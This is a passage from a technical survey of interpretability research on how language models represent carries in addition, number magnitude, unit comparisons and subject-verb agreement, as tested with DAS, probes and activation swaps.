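In Gemma4, swapping the 11 most aligned directions and the other 11 separately recovers only 30 per cent of the effect in total, so most of it requires swapping both halves at once. The circles are visible but do not control the answer by themselves. Probes have the same limitation, since they can read information that the model does not use.

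The contrast with Llama is less clear-cut than the figures of 84 and 23 suggest. The 11 directions make up about two thirds of Llama's subspace but only half of Gemma4's. Even in Llama, most of the length of these "Fourier-aligned" directions lies outside the Fourier planes. Juan and colleagues suggest that modern multimodal models spread numbers over more directions, but comparing one model of each kind cannot establish that. Tokenization may also matter. Llama writes a two-digit number as a single token, so its last state has to determine the whole number, whereas Gemma4's only has to determine the first digit.

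### The carry in 17 + 25

The school method of addition, written as a small algorithm, has the carry as a variable:

1. Set CARRY to 1 if the units digits add up to 10 or more, and to 0 otherwise. Here 7 + 5 = 12, so CARRY is 1.
2. Write the last digit of that total as the units digit, here 2.
3. Add the tens digits and CARRY to get the tens digit, here 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.

Suppose the source is 30 + 47, where the units add up to 7 and CARRY is 0. Overwriting CARRY with 0 on the base changes only the third step, and the algorithm outputs 32. No one doing either sum correctly would write 32, which makes it a useful test. Other outputs would suggest that the swap had moved something else:

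| Output after the swap | What the swap seems to have moved |
|---|---|
| 32 | The carry alone |
| 37 | The total of the units digits, which sets both the carry and the units digit |
| 47 | The units digit of the answer alone |
| 72 | The tens digit of the answer alone |
| 77 | The whole answer |
| 42 | Nothing that the answer depends on |

Accuracy on this test counts every output except 32 as the same failure.

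The MIB benchmark uses this pair to explain its arithmetic task, in which Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They searched every layer at the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt. Half of their test pairs are random, like the one above. In the other half, the output should always change, as when the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71. Replacing the base's carry with the source's turns 92 into 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so this pair cannot distinguish moving the carry from copying the answer.

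An intervention that did nothing would be right for about a quarter of all pairs, namely the random ones with the same carry in both sums. If the other designed pairs resemble the example, copying the source's answer would be right for about half. These are the best-layer scores in per cent, with the average over layers in brackets:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 35 (31) | 65 (54) |
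| Neuron mask | 43 (33) | 58 (47) |
| Principal components | 44 (32) | 56 (37) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 44 (32) | 55 (38) |
| Whole state | 35 (29) | 45 (35) |

Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance-level and the Llama results as "only faint signs of success". Even DAS, in its best layer, scores only about 15 points above what copying the answer could achieve. The benchmark excludes sums that the model gets wrong, so poor arithmetic does not explain these results. Mueller and colleagues think the two models differ because Llama treats a two-digit number as one token and Gemma-2 splits it into digits.

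### Carries in four-digit sums

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, built a test in which neither the units digit nor the whole answer could stand in for the carry. The test used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage of post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Dalton ran Boundless DAS on the checkpoint trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and on the final model, which was also trained on preferences between answers and with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

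In each pair, the carry into one column differs, while the answer digit in the column before it is the same. Changing the carry must also leave the next column alone. A pair that follows these rules is:

- **Base:** 2341 + 1122 = 3463. The units add up to 3, so there is no carry.
- **Source:** 5164 + 2719 = 7883. The units add up to 13, so the carry is 1.

The units digit of both answers is 3, so copying it would change nothing. Copying the carry should change the base's answer to 3473.

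Dalton trained on 1,024 pairs, tried four layers and two positions, and chose the best setting on another 256 pairs. The best setting for both checkpoints was layer 7, just before the model worked on the relevant column. The table shows the results for 64 held-out pairs.

| | After SFT | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, out of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Exact predicted answer | 1.6% | 12.5% |
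| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

Both searches failed, even though they could swap half of the state. They scored only 3.1 and 9.4 per cent on the pairs used for tuning, so overfitting does not explain the failure. Both subspaces are so close to half the size of the state that the learned boundary may hardly have moved from its starting point.

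The checkpoints' counts, 1 pair and 8, are too small to conclude that later training made the carry easier to move. Dalton's other tests found no such difference. Linear probes read the incoming carry at the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 71.1 per cent after SFT and 73.8 per cent in the final model, compared with 57.3 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, they were barely more accurate than this baseline. Pushing the state along the probes' directions made the predicted answer no more likely than pushing it along random directions.

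The two checkpoints differed more in the reasoning they wrote. On 100 problems, Dalton gave each model complete reasoning written by each checkpoint. Replacing the SFT model's reasoning with the final model's raised the SFT model's accuracy from 89 to 96 per cent and the final model's from 91 to 95 per cent.

### Digits that change one at a time

If a model handles each column separately, it should be possible to change one digit of the answer without changing the others. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found groups of neurons that allow this in the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. For each digit position, they selected the neurons whose activity best distinguished the possible digit sums, such as 7 + 1 in the units. They then replaced one group's activity with its activity on another sum.

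In one example, the base is 347 + 231 = 578 and the source is 261 + 512 = 773. Replacing the units group changed the answer to 573, which has the source's units digit and the base's hundreds and tens digits. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which only the intended digit of the model's answer changed. All of these models write a three-digit number as a single token, so the digit structure does not come from how they split numbers into tokens.

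| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51.0 | 33.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49.0 | 19.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24.0 | 15.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64.0 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

These scores are somewhat inflated because Baeumel and colleagues report them at the best selection threshold for each group. The groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the three addition groups. Still, the effects were fairly specific. Replacing the hundreds group in that model raised the probability of the intended answer by 45.6 percentage points. The largest side effect was a 5.0-point rise in the probability of an answer that also took the tens digit from the source.

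The sums in this table involve no carries, so they cannot show how one column affects the next. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. But Dalton notes that patching these mechanisms did not adjust the carry correctly.

### Why the searches miss the carry

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no linear subspace can isolate. Dalton adds that the search may have been run in the wrong place or the training may have failed.

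A non-linear carry is not enough to explain the failure in Olmo. Dalton also copied the entire state at the eight tokens before the target column, at layer 27, which would transfer a carry in any form. This never produced the predicted answer on 64 pairs. Dalton had chosen the layer and the number of tokens by trying 31 layers and three lengths on 16 other problems. The carry could still be non-linear in the short sums in MIB. Copying the whole state at the last token also copies the answer, so the low score for this in MIB is not evidence about the form of the carry.

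For Olmo, a better explanation is that the edit was made in the wrong place, because the model can write out its working and then reread it. In another experiment, Dalton stopped the models from attending to the written step that used a carry. The digit in that column changed little more often than when a random step was hidden. When Dalton also hid the previous step, which had produced the carry, the final model's digit changed significantly more often than when two random steps were hidden. The model can apparently recover a carry from more than one place, so editing the state in one place may leave an intact copy elsewhere. However, hiding both steps also disturbed other digits, so this evidence is not specific to carries.

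This explanation is much less plausible for MIB. The carry depends on both units digits, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no token before the end of the second number can contain the carry. Mueller and colleagues searched the last token of the second number and the last token of the prompt in every layer. The carry could still be spread over both tokens, and then swapping only one of them would not be enough.

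For short sums, the most plausible explanation is therefore that the model has no separate carry. A model can add correctly without one. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which described one pathway that estimates the rough size of the result and another that finds its last digit. For 17 + 25, the first might give "about 40" and the second "ends in 2", and 42 is the only number close to 40 that ends in 2. Nothing in this method corresponds to the carry, so no swap could move it. Alternatively, the model may store the total of the units digits and derive both the units digit and the carry from it. Moving that total would change both, for example turning 42 into 37, and the accuracy score would count this as an ordinary wrong answer. Breaking down the wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations.

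## The size of numbers and the comparison of quantities

A model needs exact digits to write the answer to a sum, but it needs only the order of two numbers to say which is larger. A single direction along which larger numbers lie further out would be enough to represent that order, so a search might find a very small subspace. Measurements are harder to compare because their units matter too. For example, 500 m has a larger number than 3 km but is the shorter length.

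### Who was born first

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, studied comparisons of numbers that are not in the prompt. To answer "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", a model has to recall two birth years, 1985 and 1987, and compare them. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also tested Llama on comparisons of death years and the latitudes of places.

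They took 5,000 entities from Wikidata, a public database, dropped those whose values the model got wrong, and wrote 5,000 yes-or-no questions about pairs of the remaining entities. With the best of ten prompts, Llama answered about 75 per cent of the birth and death questions correctly, but only 56 per cent of the latitude questions.

They used partial least squares to find directions that predict the year or latitude. Five directions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variance in each property. They then pushed the state at the last token of the second name along the first of these directions and counted how often the answer changed.

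The push changed the answer clearly more often than a push along a random direction for births and deaths. The gap was much smaller for latitudes, which is unsurprising because Llama was close to guessing on that task. In all three models, the effect disappeared about halfway through the layers. In Mistral, it peaked around layer 11 and was gone by layer 16. By then, the model has probably passed the year on to later tokens, so changing it at the name no longer affects the answer.

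This is good evidence that the direction affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing the year. If the push makes Messi seem older, it should turn some answers from "Yes" to "No" and leave every "No" unchanged. The score counts any change of answer, so a direction that only made the model more likely to answer "No" would also score well. El-Shangiti and colleagues also say that the result depends heavily on the size of the push, which they did not explore fully.

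### Which of two numbers is larger

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran a more exact test in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is", and the model answered correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers.

Their design separates the size of a number from its digits:

- **Base:** the maximum of 12 and 61 (61)
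- **Source:** the maximum of 99 and 61 (99)

Suppose we copy part of the state at the first number from the source to the base. If the answer stays 61, the copied part does not affect it. If the answer becomes 99, the copied part supplies its digits. If the answer becomes 12, the copied part carries only the information that the first number is large, and the model takes that number's digits from the base prompt. Like the "32" in the carry test, "12" is wrong for both questions.

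Hindupur and colleagues trained a one-dimensional DAS direction at the last token of the first number, after layer 13 of 28. Swapping activations along this direction gave the "12" type of answer in 94.0 per cent of 400 test pairs. An intervention that did nothing would score zero. They trained on 128 pairs because a direction trained on 16 scored 100 per cent on those pairs but only 68.8 per cent on new ones. A second run from a different random start found almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99). With three-digit numbers, the directions from the two runs were less similar (0.82) and scored 86 and 80 per cent.

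One reason for caution is that swapping the entire state at the same place gave the expected answer in only 0.3 per cent of cases. The full swap includes the change along the learned direction, so either something else in the source state cancels that change, or the one-dimensional swap works by a route that the model does not normally use. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that DAS can find such shortcuts. Their best reply is that they traced the computation from this direction through an attention head and individual neurons.

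### Adding two numbers without mixing them up

The earliest place where the model can compare the numbers is the last token of the second one. An attention head in layer 14 looks back from there to the first number, whatever its value, and copies information about its size. The residual stream at the second number then holds both sizes as a sum:

shared part of the state = v₁ · f₁(y₁) + v₂ · f₂(y₂)

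Here y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers, v₁ and v₂ are directions, and f₁ and f₂ are increasing functions. Hindupur and colleagues call this additive mixing.

The sum is useful only if the directions differ. If both sizes counted positively along the same direction, 60 and 10 would give the same total as 10 and 60, and later layers could not distinguish the two orders. Before the copy, the two numbers lie along fairly similar directions at their own tokens. The copy puts the first number along a new direction, almost at right angles to the second number's (cosine −0.08). The directions v₁ and v₂ span a plane, and a straight line in that plane separates the pairs whose first number is larger from the rest.

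The table shows how often each swap made the model write the expected number in full. In the first column of results, the base and source differ in their first number, and in the second column they differ in their second number. All the swaps are at the last token of the second number.

| What the experimenters swapped | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, in the output of the copying head only | 46.0% | 0.0% |
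| v₁, in the residual stream after the copy | 71.0% | |
| v₂ | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| v₁ and v₂, as two separate swaps | 67.5% | 88.0% |
| The whole plane, after the copy | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| The entire state after layer 14 | 82.5% | 11.5% |

As the formula predicts, each direction affects only its own number. Swapping both separately comes fairly close to swapping the plane, though the 13-point gap in the first column is not negligible. Hindupur and colleagues take this closeness as evidence that the model adds the two parts. The one head doesn't seem to do all the copying, because swapping v₁ in the residual stream has a much larger effect than swapping it in that head's output. The apparent failure in the last row comes mostly from the model mixing digits from the base and the source. With 55 and 33 in the base and 55 and 70 in the source, the model wrote 30, taking the "3" from the base and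 the "0" from the copied state.

They could not use DAS to find v₂ because the direction it learned there partly recorded which number was larger instead of the size of the second number. DAS does not favor one over the other, since both produce the right output. So they used the first principal component instead.

Neurons in the feed-forward blocks compute the answer from the plane in two steps. Some neurons in layer 14 respond only when the numbers fall in a certain range, or compare them only within such a range. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal for the whole range. Hindupur and colleagues identified six important neurons in each layer, out of 37,888 neurons across the two layers. Holding these 12 at their base values greatly weakened the effect of swapping the plane.

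When the prompt lists three numbers, the model seems to record at each one whether it is the largest so far, and an attention head at the end of the prompt collects these records. The evidence for this is weaker, because the swaps moved the model's scores but changed its answer so rarely that IIA was not useful.

### A curve or a line

The states for different numbers form a curve when plotted along two of the principal components. Swapping along one direction still controls the comparison, because the coordinate along that direction keeps rising as the number grows. The shape of the states can matter for other tasks, and a model may use circles for the last digit of a sum. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to quantities that have an order, and they cite a study of line-breaking in which a model uses the curve itself.

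"Linear" here means that one direction is enough; the numbers need not be evenly spaced along it. In Qwen, the coordinate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number, so going from 10 to 20 moves it about as far as going from 40 to 80.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured this spacing for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with seven to eight billion parameters. In the Llama layers where the pattern was clearest, the distances between states had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the differences between the logarithms of the numbers, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with the differences between the numbers themselves. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in every layer included in the main test.

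The pattern in how a model represents numbers can be clear at a layer where it has little causal effect. Cacioli trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number, then pushed the model's hidden state along the probe's direction while the model compared expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". At layer 5 of Llama, where the spacing of the numbers was less regular, the push moved the probability of the answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push along a random direction. At layer 23, where the spacing was most regular, the ratio was only 1.2.

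Even the larger effect is much smaller than the 94 per cent for Qwen, but the methods differ considerably. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 26 numbers perfectly in infinitely many ways, so the direction it found may not be the one the model uses. Layer 23 may also be too late to affect the comparison. The birth-year direction stopped working at about layer 16, and Qwen had finished comparing its numbers by layer 15. The numbers could stay neatly arranged in later layers after the model has compared them.

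### 3 km or 500 m

Comparing quantities in different units adds a conversion step. In the models Cacioli tested, the states for equal quantities in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than the states for different quantities in the same unit. Both models tested on mixed units also did no better than chance at comparing durations or distances given in different units. A model without a common scale for distances in "km" and "m" would need some other way to compare them.

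To answer "Which is larger, 3 km or 500 m?", the textbook method converts both lengths to one unit, so 3 km becomes 3,000 m, which is more than 500 m. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this method against three other hypotheses about how language models compare quantities. Their variables are base-10 logarithms, which turn multiplication by a unit's size into addition. For this example, the four hypotheses work out as follows, with the metre as the common unit.

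| Hypothesis | Variables | Values | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths | Each length in metres | 3.48 and 2.70 | 3.48 − 2.70 = 0.78 |
| Differences | Difference between the numbers; difference between the units | −2.22 and 3 | −2.22 + 3 = 0.78 |
| Number difference and units | Difference between the numbers; each unit | −2.22, 3 and 0 | −2.22 + 3 − 0 = 0.78 |
| Separate parts | Each number; each unit | 0.48, 3, 2.70 and 0 | 0.48 + 3 − 2.70 − 0 = 0.78 |

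The total is 0.78, the logarithm of 6, because 3 km is six times as long as 500 m. A positive total means the first quantity is larger. All four hypotheses predict the same answer to any ordinary question, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

Each intervention takes a different variable from each source. Suppose the lengths are 200 m and 700 m in the first source, and 2 m and 30 m in the second. Under the second hypothesis, the base gets the number difference of the first source, −0.54, and the unit difference of the second, 0. The total is negative, so the answer should change to "500 m". Under the first hypothesis, the base gets the first length of the first source, 200 m, and the second length of the second source, 30 m. Since 200 m is longer, the answer should still be "3 km".

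Sasaki and colleagues trained DAS separately for each hypothesis, with 20,000 interventions for training and 1,000 for testing. Half of the interventions should change the answer, so chance is 0.50. The interventions worked best at the last token of the second unit, the first point at which both quantities are complete. At that token, in Qwen3-4B-Base with metric lengths, the two differences had an IIA of 0.88 at layer 8 and 0.92 to 0.96 at layer 20, depending on the random seed. The other three hypotheses scored above chance but below the two differences at every layer reported.

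The search for the two units separately, the third hypothesis, did worse than the search for the "unit difference", which suggests that the subspace for the difference does not simply hold the two units side by side. The hypotheses ranked in the same order for imperial lengths, masses, and mixtures of metric and imperial units, and in most layers of five other Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

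All these searches swapped 1,024 dimensions in total, divided equally among the variables, so each difference had 512. The two differences still ranked first when Sasaki and colleagues repeated the test with totals of 256, 512 and 2,048, so the result does not depend on using 1,024 dimensions. But even the smallest total gave each difference 128 dimensions, far more than the single directions that worked for bare numbers in Qwen2.5. They did not try a single direction, so the results do not show how many dimensions the comparison needs, and a subspace this large needs careful interpretation as evidence about encoding. Their task was also much broader than the one with bare numbers, covering numbers from 0.001 to almost 10,000.

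### Is it a heuristic?

The search favoured the number difference and the unit difference over the lengths that the textbook method computes. Sasaki and colleagues call the model's method heuristic, meaning that it relies on cues that usually but not always give the right answer. The DAS result alone does not establish that, because the winning algorithm adds the exact number difference to the exact unit difference, and that sum always gives the correct answer without conversion to a common unit.

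The evidence for a heuristic comes from the models' mistakes. Accuracy was high when one quantity was much larger than the other and fell sharply when they were close. In "110 cm or 1.2 m", for example, the first number is larger by 1.96 orders of magnitude and the second unit is larger by 2, so the differences almost cancel. Sasaki and colleagues fitted linear regressions to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer to the other. The table shows the share of the variation that each regression explained on new examples. "Close" means that the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

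| What the regression used | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Only the signs of the two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The exact differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| The two lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The exact total, which gives the right answer | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The signs record only which number is larger and which unit is larger, so they are the same for "3 km or 500 m" as for "3 km or 5,000 m", although the answers differ. In a close comparison between different metric units of length, the two signs are always opposite. They can then help to predict the model's preference only if the model leans consistently towards the larger unit or towards the larger number. A model that leaned this way would make the kind of systematic error that the regression picks up.

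The interventions show that the number difference and the unit difference steer the answer better than the two lengths do. The regressions suggest that the model uses these differences crudely, but they only describe which answers it favors. An intervention that swapped the signs but left the exact differences in place would test this directly.

These results apply to answers that a model gives immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning first, often converted the units explicitly. When asked about 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second.

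## Subject number and verb agreement

To continue "The author near the senators" with "is", a model has to retain the number of "author" after processing a plural noun. Grammatical number has only two values in English, so a single direction could encode it, as one direction in Qwen2.5 encoded how large a number was.

### A number subspace in BERT

Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, looked for subject number in BERT without using the model's predictions. They followed the procedure of Elazar and colleagues, training a series of linear probes on 4,000 states at the subject position to distinguish singular from plural subjects and erasing each probe's direction before training the next. This gave them up to eight directions.

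Where Elazar and colleagues deleted information, Hao and Linzen tried to reverse it. If b₁ to b₈ are the directions and λ₁ to λ₈ are the coordinates of a state h along them, the edit is:

new state = h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

Setting α = 1 makes the coordinates zero, and α = 2 reverses their signs, so a coordinate of 3 becomes −3. The edit needs no source sentence. Hao and Linzen tried α values of 2, 3 and 5 with subspaces of two, four and eight dimensions. Their main figures use the strongest combination, α = 5 with eight dimensions, which changes a coordinate of 3 to −12. That is probably farther from zero than the coordinates of most real plural subjects. Weaker settings gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

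The test sentences had a relative clause in place of "near the senators" in our example, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". BERT had to fill in the hidden verb with "is" or "are", and its accuracy was 91.7 per cent. Accuracy fell to 15.4 per cent when Hao and Linzen edited the state at every position in layer 8, and to 57.5 per cent when they edited only the subject's position in that layer.

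By repeating the edit in each layer, they could follow the number of "author" through the network:

- In layers 0 to 6, editing the subject's position alone brought accuracy close to zero, provided that no other word revealed the subject's number.
- Some sentences had a second clue, such as the singular verb "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers is happy". Editing the subject alone then had no effect, and neither did editing the subject and "admires" together, so the information had spread further.
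- In layers 10 to 12, directions learned at the subject's position had no effect wherever Hao and Linzen applied them. Directions learned at the hidden verb's position still worked, and editing that position in layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6 per cent.

Information about number therefore moves from the subject to the position where BERT has to predict the verb. Hao and Linzen found similar effects in 25 copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. They also moved the representations of words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Moving them along eight random directions made BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts, about 53 times higher. This suggests that the number directions are specific to number, although a word such as "near" may have small coordinates along them, in which case the edit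 would hardly change it.

### Turning syntactic tests into swaps

The CausalGym benchmark of Arora and colleagues starts from SyntaxGym, a collection of tests that look only at a model's predictions. For our example, SyntaxGym compares four sentences:

- The author near the senators is good.
- The author near the senators are good. (ungrammatical)
- The authors near the senator is good. (ungrammatical)
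- The authors near the senator are good.

A model passes if it assigns the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one after each subject. A swap needs minimal pairs in which both sentences are correct, and many more of them than a SyntaxGym test provides, which has fewer than 50 items.

Arora and colleagues therefore kept the grammatical sentences and treated their parts as slots in a template: a subject, a preposition, a second noun and a verb. Combining parts from different sentences gives many new pairs. The second noun, or *distractor*, could mislead a model about the verb's number, and it stays the same within a pair.

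Arora and colleagues adapted SyntaxGym's 33 tests into 29 tasks. They dropped two tests that gave no usable pairs, merged six into three and wrote a new one. Three of the 29 tasks test agreement between subject and verb.

For each task, they learn a separate direction at the last token of every region of the sentence, in every layer. Our example has five regions before the verb ("The", "author", "near", "the", "senators"), so a model with 32 layers needs about 160 searches for this task. The 400 training examples come from 200 sampled pairs, each used both ways so that the search finds a direction that can change "is" to "are" and "are" to "is". The 100 test examples come from 50 other pairs used the same way, and no test sentence appears in the training set.

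The table shows the log odds-ratios for the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B, and illustrates the sentence types with words from our example. The model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in 99 per cent of cases on all three tasks.

| Sentence type | DAS | Linear probe | Difference of means | First principal component | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author near the senators | 4.93 | 4.16 | 3.44 | 0.32 | 4.56 |
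| The author that hated the senators | 5.23 | 4.42 | 3.56 | 0.32 | 4.68 |
| The author that the senators hated | 5.82 | 6.16 | 4.31 | 0.31 | 5.55 |

A score of 4.93 means the swap multiplies the odds in favour of the source's verb by about 140. Random directions scored 0.01, and the first principal component did little better.

Copying one direction thus has about as much effect on agreement as copying the entire state at the same place. Averaged over all 29 tasks in this model, DAS scored 9.95 and the whole-state swap 4.20, so DAS often produced a much larger change than the source sentence would have caused. On agreement, DAS exceeds the whole-state swap by only 5 to 12 per cent, which makes its result easier to trust here.

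The control task is less informative for this variable because one of its arbitrary answers, "give", is a plural verb form, which a change in the subject's number can easily affect. On the sentences with "near", selectivity was 3.58 for DAS, 4.76 for the difference of means, 5.83 for the probe and 6.28 for the whole state. All but the DAS figure are higher than the raw scores, so those swaps must have scored below zero on the control, moving the odds between "dog" and "give" in the wrong direction. If we count negative control scores as zero, selectivity is about 4.2 for the probe, 3.6 for DAS and 3.4 for the difference of means. DAS has no clear advantage on agreement once we allow for what it can do with arbitrary answers, but the other methods' lead is smaller than the original selectivity figures suggest.

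### An axis from activity and gradients

DAS learns a subspace from the effects of its own swaps. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, uses Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) to find an agreement direction without training on swaps. ACE also uses the model's output, but only to measure how sensitive the output is to each direction.

1. The experimenter runs the model on 600 prompts that stop before the verb, records the state at the last token and subtracts the average state.
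2. For each prompt, the experimenter takes the model's scores for "are" and "were", subtracts its scores for "is" and "was", and computes the gradient of the result. The gradient gives the rate at which this verb score would change if the state moved slightly in any direction.
3. A singular value decomposition combines the states with the gradients. It ranks directions by a combination of how much the states vary along them and how strongly the verb score responds to them.
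4. The top-ranked directions form the *core*.

In the simplest case, the gradient is the same vector w for every prompt, and the core is the direction Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the states. Suppose the states have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them, and w = (1, 1). Then Cw = (9, 1), so the core lies mostly along the axis where the states vary more. If w is the least-squares classifier for plural and singular prompts, then w is proportional to C⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the two class averages. Cw is then proportional to d, so ACE and the difference of means give the same direction.

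Schiffman applied the method to six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million parameters to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each, one direction was much stronger than the rest. The second direction's squared singular value was at most 1/40 of the first's, and in Qwen2.5 it was 1/531. GPT-2 Large's core comes from the very end of the network, where the verb score depends linearly on the state, so the method can find only one direction there. One layer earlier, where that limit does not apply, the ratio was still about 1/2,500.

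Schiffman then tested each direction in three ways. The first keeps the state's coordinate along the direction and sets everything else to its average. The second sets only that coordinate to its average, and the third reflects the state across the average. The measure is the probability that a plural prompt gets a higher verb score than a singular one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means the order is always reversed.

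| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Only the axis kept | Axis removed | State reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

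Reflection reversed the preference almost completely in all six. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", it lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

The scores in the removal column are well below 0.5, which is about what we would expect if the axis held everything the model knew about number. This is likely because the distractor always has the opposite number to the subject, as in "The author near the senators". A model that has lost the number of "author" but still responds to "senators" would choose the wrong verb most of the time. This would also explain why keeping only the axis improves on the unchanged model, since it removes the influence of "senators" along with everything else outside the axis.

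Schiffman chose the layer in each model where reflection worked best, so the results in the last column are slightly inflated. Some of the prompts are also ungrammatical, such as "There key near the boxes".

### Reversing agreement in running text

Changing one verb in a fixed prompt is easier than changing grammar throughout a text, where each new word becomes part of the input for the next. Schiffman tried this with a version of the reflection whose strength varies:

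new state = h − 2s[(h − μ)·q]q

Here q is the axis, μ is the average state and s is the strength. With s = 1, a state whose coordinate is 4 when the average is 1 moves to −2, as far below the average as it was above. Using s = 1 at every word would probably damage the text, so the procedure sets s separately for each word. It first runs the model without any edit and sets s to zero if "is", "are", "was" and "were" together have too little probability. Otherwise, it makes a small trial edit to measure how fast the preference between singular and plural verbs changes, then sets s to the value that should push the preference just past the balance point.

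All six models then wrote sentences with the wrong agreement. GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the American Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal", and Llama wrote that "artificial intelligence have already made great strides". Since "has" and "have" were not used to find the axis, the Llama example is evidence against the idea that the axis only chooses between four verb forms. However, the evidence consists of sample texts, and Schiffman does not report error rates for each verb. The edit also acts only where a form of "to be" was already among the model's likely next words, so its effect on other verbs is unclear.

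These layers are so close to the output that the axis may hold "the next verb is plural" and no longer "the subject is plural". In an agreement task the two variables always have the same value. Comparing the axis with the *unembedding* direction, along which the output layer separates singular verbs from plural ones, helps somewhat to tell them apart. Keeping only that direction preserves agreement, but removing it does not destroy agreement, so the axis is more than the output layer's contrast between the verbs, though it could still be a prediction about the verb.

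Reflexive pronouns can help separate subject number from verb form. In "The author near the senators embarrassed himself", the verb has the same form for singular and plural subjects, so only the pronoun has to agree with the subject. Arora and colleagues have three such tasks, and in Pythia-6.9B a single DAS direction for each scored between 4.00 and 5.06, similar to the scores on verbs. But because they learned a separate direction for each task, a more informative test would be to learn a direction on "is" and "are" and check whether swapping along it changes "himself" to "themselves".

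### Do the methods find the same direction?

The methods find similar directions where anyone has compared them. Across the six models, the ACE axis and the difference of means had an average cosine similarity of 0.92, or an angle of about 23 degrees. The algebra above predicts a close match, so this is more a check on the method than an independent confirmation. Arora and colleagues do not report the angles between their directions. On the sentences with "near", the probe and the difference of means reach 84 and 70 per cent of the DAS score. We would expect this from related directions, but unrelated directions could have similar effects.

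DAS and the difference of means should differ somewhat even if the model has exactly one number variable. Let d be the difference between the source and base states, and g the gradient of the answer. If the later layers responded linearly, swapping the whole state would change the answer by d·g, and a swap along a unit direction a would change it by (a·d)(a·g). The first factor is how far the state moves, and the second is how much the answer changes per unit moved. Their product is largest when a lies halfway between d and g. If d and g have length one and are 30 degrees apart, the whole-state swap has an effect of 0.87, and a swap along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.93. The measured scores of 4.56 and 4.93 have about the same ratio. Real layers are not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how DAS can score higher than a whole-state swap on agreement without having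 found an unusual path through the network.

BERT's eight directions are harder to relate to these single ones. Hao and Linzen found theirs with probes, which may need several attempts to cover a direction that a method with access to the output finds at once. They did not report a search for a single dimension. Their results for the upper layers also show that a number direction is specific to a layer and position. A subspace learned at "author" had no effect in layer 12, although BERT was still using number in that layer.

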